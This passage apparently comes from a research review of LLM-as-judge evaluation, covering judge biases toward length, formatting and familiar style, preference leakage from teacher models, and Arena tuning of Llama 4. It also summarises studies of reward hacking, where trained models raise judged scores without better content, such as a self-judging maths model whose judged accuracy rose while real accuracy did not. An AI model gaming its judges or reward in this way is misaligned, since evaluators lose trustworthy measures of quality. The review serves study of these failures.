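This bias towards the base model doesn't explain the whole gap. The human markers were told to accept wordy answers, and they still put the base model ahead in all four pairs, by 6.5 to 16.25 points. In the 70B pair, only the base model was right on almost 14% of the questions, and only the chat model was right on 2.5%. With 400 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about four points. The chat model's extra mistakes were mostly plausible wrong names. When asked for the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, the base model correctly answered Sunil Gavaskar, while the chat model answered Sachin Tendulkar.

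Thakur and colleagues suspect that chat training made the models unlearn some facts. They also considered whether the chat models had trouble with the prompt format, but found that these models gave no more unusable answers than the base models did. The format could still have a subtler effect, for example if a chat model recalls facts better in its usual full sentences than in three words.

Three of the paper's scores differ between its full scorecard, which is the source of the figures here, and a shorter table. In the shorter table, GPT-4 Turbo's score for the 13B base model is 75.0 instead of 71.5, which would make that judge's gap 16.0, almost the same as the humans'. The full scorecard also lists a higher score for Mistral's base model under exact match (59.5) than under "contains" (57.25), which shouldn't be possible.

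### A judge can rank models well and still get the gap wrong

A judge can agree with humans on the verdicts for single answers, on the ranking of models, or on the size of the gap between two models. Measuring how much post-training changed a model requires the third kind of agreement, but papers that validate judges usually report one of the first two.

For single answers, Thakur and colleagues use Scott's π, which corrects for lucky agreement. Suppose a human and a judge each mark 80% of answers correct. They would agree on 68% even if the judge marked at random. If they actually agree on 84%, the judge has covered half the distance from 68% to 100%, so π is 0.5. For order, they use a rank correlation ρ, where 1 means the same ranking. The last column below is the average gap over the four pairs, worked out from the scorecard:

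| Scorer | Single answers (π) | Ranking (ρ) | Average base minus chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.98 | 10.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 6.4 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 11.3 |
| Contains | 0.64 | 0.99 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.94 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 0.71 | 29.6 |

Mistral 7B ranks the nine models as well as GPT-4 Turbo does, but it estimates the gap at little more than half its real size. JudgeLM's average gap matches the human average exactly, but only because its errors cancel out. It overestimates the 13B gap by 13.5 points and underestimates the other three.

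A simple model from the same paper helps explain the narrow gaps. Suppose a judge marks an answer properly with probability P_c, and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P₊. If a model's true score is s, the judge will on average give it

P_c · s + (1 − P_c) · P₊

The second term is the same for every model, so the measured gap is P_c times the true gap. Leniency (a high P₊) cancels out of the gap, as a judge's severity does, but guessing shrinks it. For Llama 3 70B, P_c is 0.87, so the predicted average gap is 9.8 points, close to the observed 10.1. For Mistral 7B, the predicted gap is 7.9 points and the observed gap is 6.4.

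For Gemma 2B, the formula predicts 4.3 points, but the actual figure is 29.6. Gemma gave the base models too much credit, and in three of the four pairs it also marked the chat models down, so its mistakes weren't random guesses. Before trusting the gap a judge reports between two models, an evaluator should have humans mark a sample from each and check whether the judge's errors fall equally on both, which a single agreement figure for the pooled answers can't show.

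Pooling scores across prompts can also hide a judge's weakness at choosing between two answers to the same prompt, which is the choice needed to compare a base model with its post-trained version. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that such a judge's scores can still agree well with the reference overall, because some prompts get better answers than others.

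Judges can also rank responses similarly but give them different average scores. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), the scores from DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.895, but DeepSeek's were 0.122 lower on average. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare a base model's score from one publication with an assistant's score from another that used a different judge.

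LLM judges can get even the ranking wrong when the systems are of different kinds. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems that rank documents with a language model against "Oracle" rankers that don't use one. The Oracle rankers came out on top under human labels, but the LLM judges reversed the order completely. Base and post-trained models are more alike than these systems, but the result is a reason not to validate a judge only on assistants.

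### Prompted base models on another benchmark

Trivia has right answers. For open-ended questions, the ratings by Lin and colleagues had suggested that a base model with the URIAL prompt could match a chat model. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested this on MT-Bench, with these marks out of ten from GPT-4:

| Model | First question, base with URIAL | First question, post-trained | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
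|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had used, was still about level with its chat version, but the newer models were not level with theirs. Post-training may have improved the newer models more, or URIAL may suit them less, since Lin and colleagues chose its examples using older models.

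The follow-up scores are low partly because the examples in URIAL's prompt all end after one answer, so they don't show the model how to handle a second question. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, closing almost half the gap to the post-trained version's 7.73.

The settings for choosing each next word also affect the scores. With the settings from the URIAL code, which always take the most likely word after penalising repetition, Mistral's base model scored 6.52 on the first question without any examples. Adding the URIAL prompt raised that score by less than half a point. The post-trained model scored about the same under every setting tested, so a careless choice of settings would lower only the base model's score and widen the gap between the two models.

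On AlpacaEval, the same base model had a length-controlled win rate of only 2.9% without examples and 8.2% with URIAL, a rise of 1.1 in log-odds. These win rates alone would suggest that the model can hardly answer at all, whereas its MT-Bench marks would suggest that it hardly needs examples. The two benchmarks differ in their questions, judge, scoring format and use of an opponent, so we can't tell from these results which difference is responsible.

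Giving both models the same prompt isn't neutral either, since the URIAL prompt lowered the post-trained Mistral's score on the first question from 7.92 to 7.58.

### Which judge, and what it is told

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much changing only the judge can alter a ranking. They gave five current judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine post-trained models, which form 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered 2 pairs differently from the human votes, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered 6 differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently, close to the 18 expected from a random order.

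None of the five agreed much with the voters on single comparisons. After correcting for chance, the best reached 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But each comparison had only one vote, so some of the disagreement is noise in the votes. Opus may also have been right where the voters were wrong.

Evaluators without human votes often check a result by repeating the test with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs where human votes showed a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right winner in 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so repeating the test didn't catch it. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on 7 of them. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. In both cases, an evaluator without human votes would see only that two judges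 agreed.

Changing the judge would probably reverse the winner less often when a base model is compared with an assistant, but the trivia scores show how much it can still change the size of the gap.

Rewording the judge's prompt changes many individual scores but often has less effect on the overall result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two prompts with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, though the test had only ten questions and two judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that rewording the prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point, while overall agreement with human scores stayed largely stable.

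Bigger changes to the prompt are riskier. When *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced a structured rubric with a single sentence, the judge Qwen3-32B agreed with the correct labels 4.8 to 6.5 points less often on one model's outputs. With another judge and another model, the effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction. If the effect depends on which model's answers the judge is reading, it won't cancel out in a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version.

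A judge may also ignore its criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge: Concerning Rubric Artifacts* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the meaning of the rubric while keeping the answers fixed. The verdict should have flipped every time, but Gemma's flipped in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA's in 32.2%. A language model wrote the reversed rubrics, so a few may have been faulty, but it is unlikely that most were. Telling such a judge to ignore formatting might have little effect.

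Reference answers can make a judge more accurate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave the small judge Qwen 3 4B an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet along with the two candidates. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on difficult chat comparisons with a known better answer. In a comparison with a base model, though, a reference written by an assistant could bring back the style problem, since the judge may reward the candidate that looks more like the reference. TriviaQA's references avoid this problem because they are bare facts.

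### The opponent and the scoring format

A win rate also depends on the opponent, even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose an assistant is 2.0 log-odds stronger than its base model. Against an opponent halfway between them, the assistant wins 73% of the time and the base model 27%, a gap of 46 points. Against an opponent 3.0 log-odds stronger than the assistant, the assistant wins 4.7% of the time and the base model 0.7%, a gap of 4 points.

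Real judges also add inconsistencies. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only a fifth of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The difference is about 0.2 in log-odds, which is small compared with most gaps between base and post-trained models.

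The larger problem for a base model is an opponent that nearly always wins. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 opponents and found that the strongest and weakest gave the least accurate rankings. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the other models. The match between the rankings and human votes differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. This comparison is slightly uneven because the extremes of 22 opponents will tend to lie further apart than those of five judges.

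Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing two models directly when they are natural opponents, as a base model and its post-trained version are. If one side wins nearly every time, in-context examples can bring the two closer and make the comparison more informative.

Absolute ratings don't require a second answer for comparison, and they also seem less sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the losing answers in MT-Bench pairs more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open judges changed their preference in about 35% of pairwise choices, but in only 9% of cases when they rated each answer separately. When two answers were equal in quality, the judges gave them identical ratings 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

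Absolute ratings may therefore shrink the presentation bonus, but they don't remove it, and they can miss small real differences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found that direct comparison amplifies judges' biases. They proposed a compromise in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing the two. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, this did better than separate ratings.

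### Are reasoning judges steadier?

Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues ran the same small Qwen 3 models with and without this step. These are the results for the 4B model, in percent:

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Accuracy, difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Accuracy, safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
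| Same verdict after swapping the order | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Same verdict after padding the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning helped most where the worse answer was hard to spot. Length still influenced the judge when it reasoned, and padding changed about one verdict in six. On safety, a detailed rubric without reasoning was more accurate than reasoning, at 95.3%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat even when it reasoned, so reasoning doesn't make up for a weak model. The study didn't test large judges or base models' answers.

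Reasoning may also make some inconsistencies worse. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judges to reason step by step, position bias fell, but the judges more often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither model had a built-in reasoning mode, so newer models may behave differently.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdicts but had a position bias above 0.10. They also found that a judge's rank among the 21 they tested could change by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on the next. In the Arena comparisons by Han and Kim, Opus 5.5 was the least affected by the order of the answers, with consistent verdicts in 89% of cases. Haiku 4.5 was consistent in only 83%, but its ranking of the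 models was much closer to the voters'.

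## What if the training reward and the judge share the same biases?

A judge's biases matter most when developers have trained the model on a reward with similar biases. The judge will then count any change that fits those biases as an improvement, whether or not the content got better.

### How a mild preference becomes a large gain

Suppose the people who compare answers for the training data care mainly about content but slightly favour formatting. In this invented example, each unit of formatting adds 0.2 to the log-odds that they pick an answer. The reward model learns from their choices, so it also adds 0.2 per unit. Training favours any change that raises the reward, and adding headings is easier than learning facts. Formatting therefore rises by four units, while better content adds only 0.2 to the reward. The reward rises by 1.0 in total, of which 0.8 comes from formatting.

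A judge with the same bias now compares the trained model with its base model. It also scores the trained model 1.0 higher, which gives a win rate of 73%, although the content alone would give 55%. The reward model and the judge agree perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence about the content, because both give the same credit for formatting.

Even if c is small in the log-odds formula, training widens the difference x_A − x_B between a base model and its post-trained version on the features for which the reward model's c is positive.

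*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In this description, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. The invented example is milder because the content improved slightly.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length?

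Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked response length through the whole RLHF process in *A Long Way to Go*. They started with supervised fine-tuned models based on LLaMA-7B and applied RLHF with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains machine-generated conversations.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
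|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT data only weakly favored longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models could make confident predictions for only a few of the training pairs, and that these predictions mostly favored the longer answer. This pattern was easy to learn, and it also accounted for most of the confident mistakes.

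The researchers calculated the last row of the table by sorting answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards before and after RLHF within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the answers had grown so much that few bands contained both old and new ones. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, but most of the gain still came from length.

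They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the fine-tuned model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no RLHF | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated raters' preference for longer answers may be enough to explain this on Stack, where picking the longest answer worked almost as well. It isn't enough on WebGPT, where the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that RLHF's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model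 prevented padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to get longer.

They acknowledge that longer answers can be more informative. But their Stack experiments also show that RLHF can work without making answers longer. After they balanced the preference data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, the trained model wrote shorter answers than it had before RLHF and beat the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time.

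Length growth still occurs with recent judges. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using a judge's marks for its medical answers as the reward. Before training, about 4% of its answers reached 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the training judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini and 97% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

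Most of this growth was unnecessary. With a length penalty added to GPT-4o-mini's marks, only 0.2% of answers got that long, and the model scored 0.314 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 0.296 without the penalty and 0.266 for the base model. GPT-4o-mini also marked this benchmark, so the remaining gain could reflect its other biases. However, when GPT-4o-mini marked models trained on marks from Gemini and DeepSeek, they scored slightly higher than the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's marks without the penalty. This suggests that at least some of the improvement isn't specific to one judge.

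### A few hundred examples can be enough

A small amount of biased training data can be enough to bias a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all examples with lists or bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few hundred pairs in which the formatted version of an answer counted as better, and tested the reward model on pairs that differed only in formatting.

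| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers lists | Reward model prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% of the data | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.70% of the data | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Ordinary preference data would probably be harder to bias, because it also contains lists in rejected answers. After the filtering, only the added pairs taught the reward model anything about lists. As in the other tests on identical content, the percentages measure how consistent the preference is, not how strong.

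Zhang and colleagues then trained models against these rewards. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. The increase was larger with methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers, because these give more chances to find what the reward model scores highly.

In the same kind of test, GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's usual judge, preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. Human voters also preferred both features, though generally less strongly. GPT-4 also preferred emojis and links, but the human voters did not. A developer who trained a model on GPT-4's preferences and then evaluated it with GPT-4 could therefore get a higher score for adding emojis, even though human voters didn't prefer them.

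### When the judge is also the teacher

Supervised fine-tuning can create the same problem without a reward model. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, then use the stronger model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on answers to 30,000 prompts. They made three versions of each, one trained on answers from GPT-4o, one on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The three teacher models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

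Let a be a student's win rate according to its own teacher, and b its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The preference leakage score is (a − b)/(a + b), averaged over the two students. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives that same student 40%, the score is 20%. Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students largely cancels, as it did in the estimates of family preference by Awuni and colleagues.

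| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row might mean that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, but it would look the same if the two had similar preferences and each favoured the other's student as much as its own. In that case, using Llama to check GPT-4o's verdict on a GPT-4o student would add little evidence.

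Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8% when the judge was from an older series. Training with DPO on the teacher's preferences gave a score of 5.2%, so a judge's preferences seem to transfer to students more readily through its writing than through its choices. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7%.

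The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the right student among three 82% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. That fits the idea that judges respond to a familiar style, although using one model to rewrite both students' answers may also have made them more alike in other ways.

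Li and colleagues didn't compare the students with their base models, but the bonus should not cancel in that comparison, because a base model has had no such teacher. If the two judges' win rates are equally far from 50%, a leakage score of 23.6% means that each judge shifts the result by about 0.5 in log-odds. A student no better than its base model could then win about 62% of the time, even if the judge had no general preference for assistant-style answers.

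Leakage may have affected GPT-4's MT-Bench ratings of Vicuna, which Li and colleagues count among GPT-4's students. But the smaller scores for judges only related to the teacher suggest that leakage explains little of the large rise from LLaMA to Vicuna.

### Llama 4 and the human vote

Using human judges doesn't prevent the problem if developers optimise for their votes. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version, according to the announcement quoted by Willison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version reached second place, but was optimised for conversation and was not the model Meta had made available.

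LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The ordinary version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

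The chat version's high rank fairly reflected which answers voters liked, but readers could easily have taken it as evidence about the knowledge or reasoning of the model they could download. If both versions came from the same base model, as their names suggest, post-training alone moved the result by 30 places. The public record doesn't show how Meta trained the chat version or how its factual accuracy compared with the downloadable version's, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to style.

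### When the judge's score rises and quality doesn't

A bias shared by the training reward and the judge can make a real improvement look larger than it is. With more training, the improvement can stop or reverse while the judge's score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using a rubric, a list of criteria for each answer. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

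Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve by a constant amount and couldn't make the two curves diverge. That is true of a judge that is simply too strict, but not of one that consistently penalizes some feature, because training may keep increasing that feature. If Claude penalized template-like answers and training made the answers more template-like, the scores it gave would fall even if the medical content stayed the same. Yang and colleagues concede that errors that change with the model could affect their test, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

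A test with known answers avoids this uncertainty. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, but actual accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between judged and actual accuracy did not grow.

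Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

An evaluator who required judges from three model families to agree would still have accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The wrong answers that the training judge accepted also became shorter on average.

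The experiment was an extreme case because the model was banned from writing out its reasoning, which left many wrong answers that training could make convincing. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap between judged and actual accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was about 9 points, compared with 74 points under the ban.

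### Can another judge reveal the problem?

A bias shared by the reward model and the judge is harmless where users have the same preference. But preference data mostly record choices between ordinary answers, and training can push a model's answers well outside that range. For example, someone who prefers an answer with three headings to one with none may not want an answer with twelve.

Using a judge that played no part in training is a reasonable check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that the training rubric's own score is bound to rise, so the rise is not evidence of quality. Two judges from different model families confirmed the gains without using the rubric. In *Autorubric* (2026), the gain shrank from 0.039 with the training judge to 0.023 with another judge, which could be chance. The second judge marked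 newly generated answers, so the drop may not be due to the change of judge.

A new judge can miss biases in the training reward if it uses the same criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on medical rubrics, with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model with the starting model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they were not.

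The ratings without the rubric suggest why. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The starting model was already post-trained, so these changes in ratings came from an extra round of training, not from turning a base model into an assistant.

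New judges can also make the same mistake. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that answers without useful content could score highly both with a judge that had not supplied the reward and on an automatic benchmark that used yet another judge.

Changing how the judge works may help more than changing which model does the judging. Zhou's Qwen judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself and compare. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, although it could still see the other answer. This works for maths problems because the judge can simply check whether the two answers match. Two good condolence letters may share hardly a sentence, so a judge that wrote its own first would still have to decide which differences matter.

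## Do gains scored by judges appear on tests with known answers?

Zhou could tell that judged accuracy had risen without any rise in actual accuracy because a program can check the answers to maths problems. Papers on post-training often leave out such a check. Feuer and colleagues listed 19 post-training methods published between 2022 and 2024, and the papers for eight of them relied entirely on LLM judges in their main text. The practice continued in 2026, when *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* compared a new variant of DPO with older ones mainly by their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

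Some reported gains are small enough that they could be noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that a difference in judges' ratings must exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise. The median reported improvement was 0.28 points. The gain from turning a base model into an assistant is usually much larger. The rise from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench would be about 1.9 points on the same scale, so noise can't explain it.

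Feuer and colleagues took models that differ mainly in post-training and compared the scores judges gave them with their results on 19 tests with known answers.

### What moved the judge

Feuer and colleagues took the judged scores from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult and mostly technical prompts. A judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They changed the judging prompt so that the judge also gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt included an instruction not to favour long answers.

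Feuer and colleagues then calculated how closely the verdict on each criterion followed the overall score across the models. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges implicitly give style far more weight than the other criteria.

I would be wrong to read that much into a correlation, though, and so would anyone else.

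A judge would produce the same pattern if it formed a general impression and then filled in the separate verdicts to match, as the human raters did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. A factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o supports this reading. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded about equally on one common factor, so the judge hardly told them apart. But the models also included the untuned Llama 3 8B and a tiny model with 125 million parameters. Both probably lost on almost every criterion, which would raise all the correlations.

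The "style" verdict may not have measured style as the prompt defined it, which was varied, creative writing without unnecessary lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. The top-scoring model was a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on a dataset called Magpie and then trained with DPO. Its published sample answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", has many lists under bold headings and includes a good-luck message. A judge that followed the definition should have marked this answer down.

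Changing the answers gives better evidence than correlations. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from the top-scoring model in one respect and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rude, sarcastic tone | 96% |

These changes aren't equally severe. In the published example, the false fact is one item in a long, otherwise unchanged answer. The compressed version keeps almost all of the original's software suggestions but loses some explanation, such as why the chatbot might be unable to answer a question. The prompt for the sarcastic version included an instruction to try to annoy the reader, and few people would want an assistant that does that. We therefore can't use the table to work out how many errors a pleasant tone makes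 up for.

Still, 13% is a small penalty for an error in every answer. GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the errors, or it may have detected them but given them little weight. A stronger judge would help only if GPT-4o-mini missed them. Base models often write briefly and seldom sound like assistants, so they would probably lose points for the kinds of difference that lowered scores the most here, though Feuer and colleagues didn't alter any base model's answers.

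The judge did not reward every sign of quality. When the researchers added real references to another model's answers, that model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

### The same models on 19 tests

The 19 tests form SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions and gives three scores, for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge score also covers reasoning, maths and coding. Instruction following has only 740 questions. Safety has about 129,000, and nearly half of them come from BBQ, a test of social bias.

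Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different datasets, then applied DPO with the same preference data, UltraFeedback. All scores are percentages:

| Fine-tuning data | Stage | Arena-Hard (judge) | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | SFT | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie | SFT + DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Tulu | SFT | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
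| Tulu | SFT + DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat | SFT + DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's judged score, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. Its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, well outside the margin of error of 0.5. Instruction following rose by 1.9 points, but the margin of error was about 3.5 points, so the rise could be chance. Safety rose by 5 points, so the judged gain did come with a measured improvement. Safety hardly changed with the other two datasets.

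The comparison between datasets is stronger evidence against the judge than the effect of DPO. After SFT alone, the judge gave the Magpie model 18.0% and the Tulu model 4.3%, yet the Tulu model did better on all three known-answer tests. The Tulu model after SFT alone also did better on all three than the Magpie model after DPO, which the judge scored more than nine times as high. Both models started from the same base model, so an evaluator who chose between these recipes by the judge's score would have picked the one with the worse test results.

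Swapping DPO for other preference methods produced a similar conflict. Among five methods applied to the UltraChat model, the ranking by judged score was almost the reverse of the rankings by knowledge and by instruction following (rank correlation of −0.9 for each). IPO had the highest judged score and the lowest scores on both, but it also had the highest safety score, and many of the differences between methods were small.

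The paper reports two of the UltraChat figures inconsistently. Another table gives the model's judged score before DPO as 4.4% instead of 9.2%, and its safety score after DPO as 46.8% instead of 48.5%. If 46.8% is correct, DPO made the model slightly less safe instead of slightly safer.

### What supervised fine-tuning adds

Feuer and colleagues are much more positive about SFT. Across a range of datasets, models trained on more examples did better on world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with the largest effect on instruction following. Dataset size predicted these scores better than how the developers selected the examples. Only the judged score didn't follow this pattern. The correlations were weaker in a repetition that added Mistral 7B models, but the trends were the same.

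This fits the results for Vicuna-7B, where training on three thousand conversations was enough to earn the model its score from GPT-4, and training on the rest of the data improved its MMLU score. It also suggests that SFT can teach more than style, at least when there is plenty of data.

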